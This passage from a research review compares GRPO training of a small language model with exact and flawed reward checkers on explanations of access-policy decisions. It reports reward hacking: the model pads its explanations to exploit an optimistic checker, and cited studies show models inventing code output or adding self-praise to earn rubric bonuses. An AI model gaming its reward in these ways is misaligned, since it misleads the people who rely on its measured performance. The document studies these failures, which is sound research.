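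### Training with exact and flawed checkers

Arunkumar and colleagues started from a Qwen3-4B model already trained to imitate a teacher model's explanations. At each of 150 training steps, the model wrote eight explanations of one decision, and the trainer compared their rewards within the group, as GRPO does. The imitation-trained model scored 0.731 on the test, which used 96 decisions from four policies that were not in the training set. Where a cell in the table below has two numbers, they come from two training runs.

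| Checker | Flaw | True score after training | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores padding | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | Ignores padding | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome | Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noisy, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
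| Noisy, 30% | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse | Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Model judge | A language model lists the cited features | 0.865 | 26 |

The exact reward raised the score to 0.871 on average, a gain of 0.140. The two runs with this reward differ by 0.067, so differences of that size between checkers may be due to chance.

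With the sufficiency checker, the model's measured reward on the test reached 0.940 in the first run, while its true score fell to 0.667. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, although the explanations became slightly shorter. A length limit would therefore have missed this padding, though it would have caught the extra steps that Rahman and colleagues' model wrote for its learned grader. The recall-only checker led to the same padding, with a final measured reward of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692. A precision term would stop both checkers from rewarding it.

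The noisy checkers did more harm than their error rates suggest. If a checker misreads each of ten features 15% of the time, it gets at least one wrong in 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). With error rates of 15% and 30%, the model ended below its starting score. Arunkumar and colleagues call this dilution, which seems too mild a word for a net loss. The result also depended on the training settings. In an earlier version that didn't limit the size of updates, the score fell to 0.083 in the 15% run and to 0.401 even in one run with the exact checker.

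Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much better tolerance of noise when they trained a model to write Python programs. When all the test results in a group were reversed with a probability of up to 20%, the average score stayed within one point of the score from training without noise, although the intervals include losses of up to 2.9 points at 20% noise and 4.3 points at 5%. Reversing every reward in a group also reverses every advantage, so at an error rate of $p$ the average update is $1-2p$ times the correct one. At 20%, it is 60% as large and points in the right direction. Errors that differ from one answer to the next are more disruptive because they distort the comparison between answers in a group. At a 10% error rate, reversing the results of single answers instead of whole groups lowered the best score from 0.891 to 0.864.

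The coarse and outdated checkers were fairly harmless because they mostly ranked explanations correctly. An error that shifts every score in a group equally leaves the advantages unchanged, as *VeriGate* proves. Removing one rule from a policy changed 10% of decisions but misordered only about 4% of the explanations in a test set. Still, the final test used policies with other rules, so it could have missed bad explanations of the decisions that the removed rule governed.

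The model judge's result supports only a narrow conclusion, because Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, only listed which features each explanation cited, and a program still calculated the reward. Plesner and colleagues gave their judges the harder job of predicting whether code would pass its tests. The model they trained scored at best 0.900 with real test results, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter one.

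### When every answer earns the same reward

The outcome checker gave no signal in 137 of the 150 steps. The model had been told the decision, so nearly every explanation named it correctly and all eight rewards in a group were usually equal. If each explanation is right with probability $p$, all eight are right with probability $p^8$. At $p = 0.99$ this is 92% of groups, close to the 91% in the experiment. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) applies the same calculation to GRPO in general.

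A common remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard such groups and sample more questions until the batch is full. It would have helped little here, because the remaining groups would mostly have taught the model to name the decision it had been given. Because the model was given the decision, the experiment is also a poor test of outcome reward in general. Outcome reward can teach a model a good deal when it has to find the answer itself, as in the program-execution studies.

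The sufficiency checker also lost its signal in about 40% of steps, as more explanations earned full marks. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that if a model's answers all earn similar rewards, training improves it slowly, however accurate the rewards are. A short trial run can reveal this problem before a long one begins.

### Testing a checker before training

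Arunkumar and colleagues also propose a test that needs no training. They write explanations of known quality, including complete, partial and padded ones, and score each with the checker. Selection error is the share of pairs with different true quality in which the worse explanation gets the higher score. A tied score counts as half an error.

The four explanations of the intern's email form six pairs. The sufficiency checker orders four pairs correctly, ties the exact reason with the padded list, and wrongly scores the padded list above the credentials alone. A tie counts as half an error, so the checker's selection error is 1.5/6, or 0.25. An outcome checker ties every pair, so its selection error is 0.5. The sufficiency checker is also optimistic, because it overrates the four explanations by 0.21 on average. A pessimistic checker gives scores that are too low on average.

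On the training policies, the sufficiency checker's selection error was 0.209 and the outcome checker's was 0.453. The coarse, outdated and model-judge checkers, which did little harm, all had selection errors of 0.09 or less. The checkers that left the model below its starting score all had errors above 0.19. The test is useful given how few resources it takes, but it can find only the flaws that its examples expose. For instance, it detected padding because the researchers had included padded explanations.

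They went on to fit a formula for the damage, meaning the average true score with the exact checker minus the score with the flawed one:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps that gave a signal. The best-fit $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. From this, the researchers conclude that optimistic errors do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of misordering that reaches the model.

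That conclusion depends heavily on $u$. The sufficiency checker and the 15% noisy checker had similar selection errors (0.209 and 0.192) and did similar damage (0.20 to 0.23 and 0.19 to 0.22). The sufficiency checker looks worse in the formula only because fewer of its steps gave a signal. Fitting the same 13 runs to selection error alone gives slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic checkers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses the order.

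### What replicated

The replication gives stronger evidence for the asymmetry. Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote their training program in a different software framework and tried eight further configurations, using Qwen3-4B and another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. In the two runs that most closely matched the original setup, the sufficiency checker lowered performance by 0.083 and 0.093, while the 15% noisy checker lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.012. The recall-only checker lowered it by 0.122. The coarse and outdated checkers again did little harm.

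The sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, and in seven the loss was more than twice its standard error. The size of the loss did not replicate, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally. The runs with the exact checker also ended with lower scores than before, at 0.67 to 0.83 instead of 0.871. Further experiments ruled out three technical explanations for the smaller loss, including the number of weights being trained, but the cause remains unknown.

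The outcome checker's effect was less predictable. Performance fell by 0.019 in one run, but in another it fell by 0.094, as much as with the sufficiency checker, even though the outcome checker's reward stayed near the maximum throughout.

The researchers also argue that a model must be fairly competent before it can exploit a checker. When they gave Phi more imitation training first, the damage from the sufficiency checker rose from 0.017 to 0.087. That difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the idea is plausible but not established.

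### Which errors a model learns to exploit

Work on other tasks helps explain why some checker flaws do more damage than others. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with checkers that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and still calculated mostly correctly, so its accuracy rose but levelled off early. When the word was "python", the model wrote code, invented the code's output and ended with almost no right answers. The damage depended on whether the rewarded habit tended to accompany right or wrong answers.

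In these experiments, wrongly rejecting good answers did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and still learned the arithmetic. The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker initially accepted fewer wrong answers.

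Egashira and colleagues also tested using an exact checker at only some steps, for cases where one exists but takes a lot of resources to run. Using it at one step in ten was mostly enough when the flawed checker would otherwise have made progress level off, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

For a model to exploit a flaw, the flaw also has to reward something the model already does sometimes. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) took grades given by a language model and added a bonus for irrelevant features, such as self-praise or particular words. The model in training exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers suspect that in the other two it produced the rewarded feature too rarely to learn from the bonus.

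Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found little damage from naturally occurring flaws in a standard set of programming tests. The tests accept some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But a model trained on them scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems than one trained on a much larger set of tests, and a loss above 0.75 points was unlikely. The wrong programs that were rewarded varied, and the model already wrote such programs before training. Perhaps there was no single habit to learn, whereas padding raises the reward on every decision. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a larger model or longer training might reveal more damage.

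Padding also occurs outside access policies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, scoring its answers against lists of points that a good answer should include. Even with a strong judge, the answers became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Like the recall-only checker, such a list gives credit for what an answer includes but takes little or nothing off for what the answer should have left out.

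### Real policies and the missing imitation run

Arunkumar and colleagues converted 14 public policies into a form their program could check. Some came from examples for Cedar, a language that lets developers keep access rules separate from an application's code (*Cedar*, 2024). The researchers used 80 decisions from five of these policies to test the models trained on artificial ones. The two models trained with the exact checker scored 0.740 and 0.745, compared with 0.728 for the untrained model and 0.746 for the imitation-trained one. The exact-checker training did not lower scores on the real policies or significantly raise them.

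The model that had learned to pad scored highest, at 0.779, though this lead wasn't significant either. Many real policies have few features, and for those, even the F1 score that this study treats as the truth penalizes padding only weakly. If two of three features matter, citing all three gives an F1 of 0.8. If three of ten matter, citing all ten gives only 0.46.

Training on nine of the real policies was inconclusive because the task was too easy. Most reasons had only one or two features, and even the exact checker gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. None of the flawed checkers did damage distinguishable from zero.

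The study covers one kind of task and models of about four billion parameters, because an eight-billion-parameter model didn't fit in memory. It also has no run that only continued the imitation training, so the gain from 0.731 to 0.871 doesn't show that the exact reward beats more imitation. That comparison would be especially informative here, because a program that computes the true reasons can also supply correct explanations to imitate. When the researchers trained a model on such explanations in an early attempt on the real policies, it already earned an average reward of 0.978 in training, which left little room for the reward to improve it. In the replication, tripling the imitation training before the reward training raised the final score with the exact checker from 0.758 to 0.791 and 0.819 in two runs with Qwen, and from 0.672 to 0.764 with Phi.
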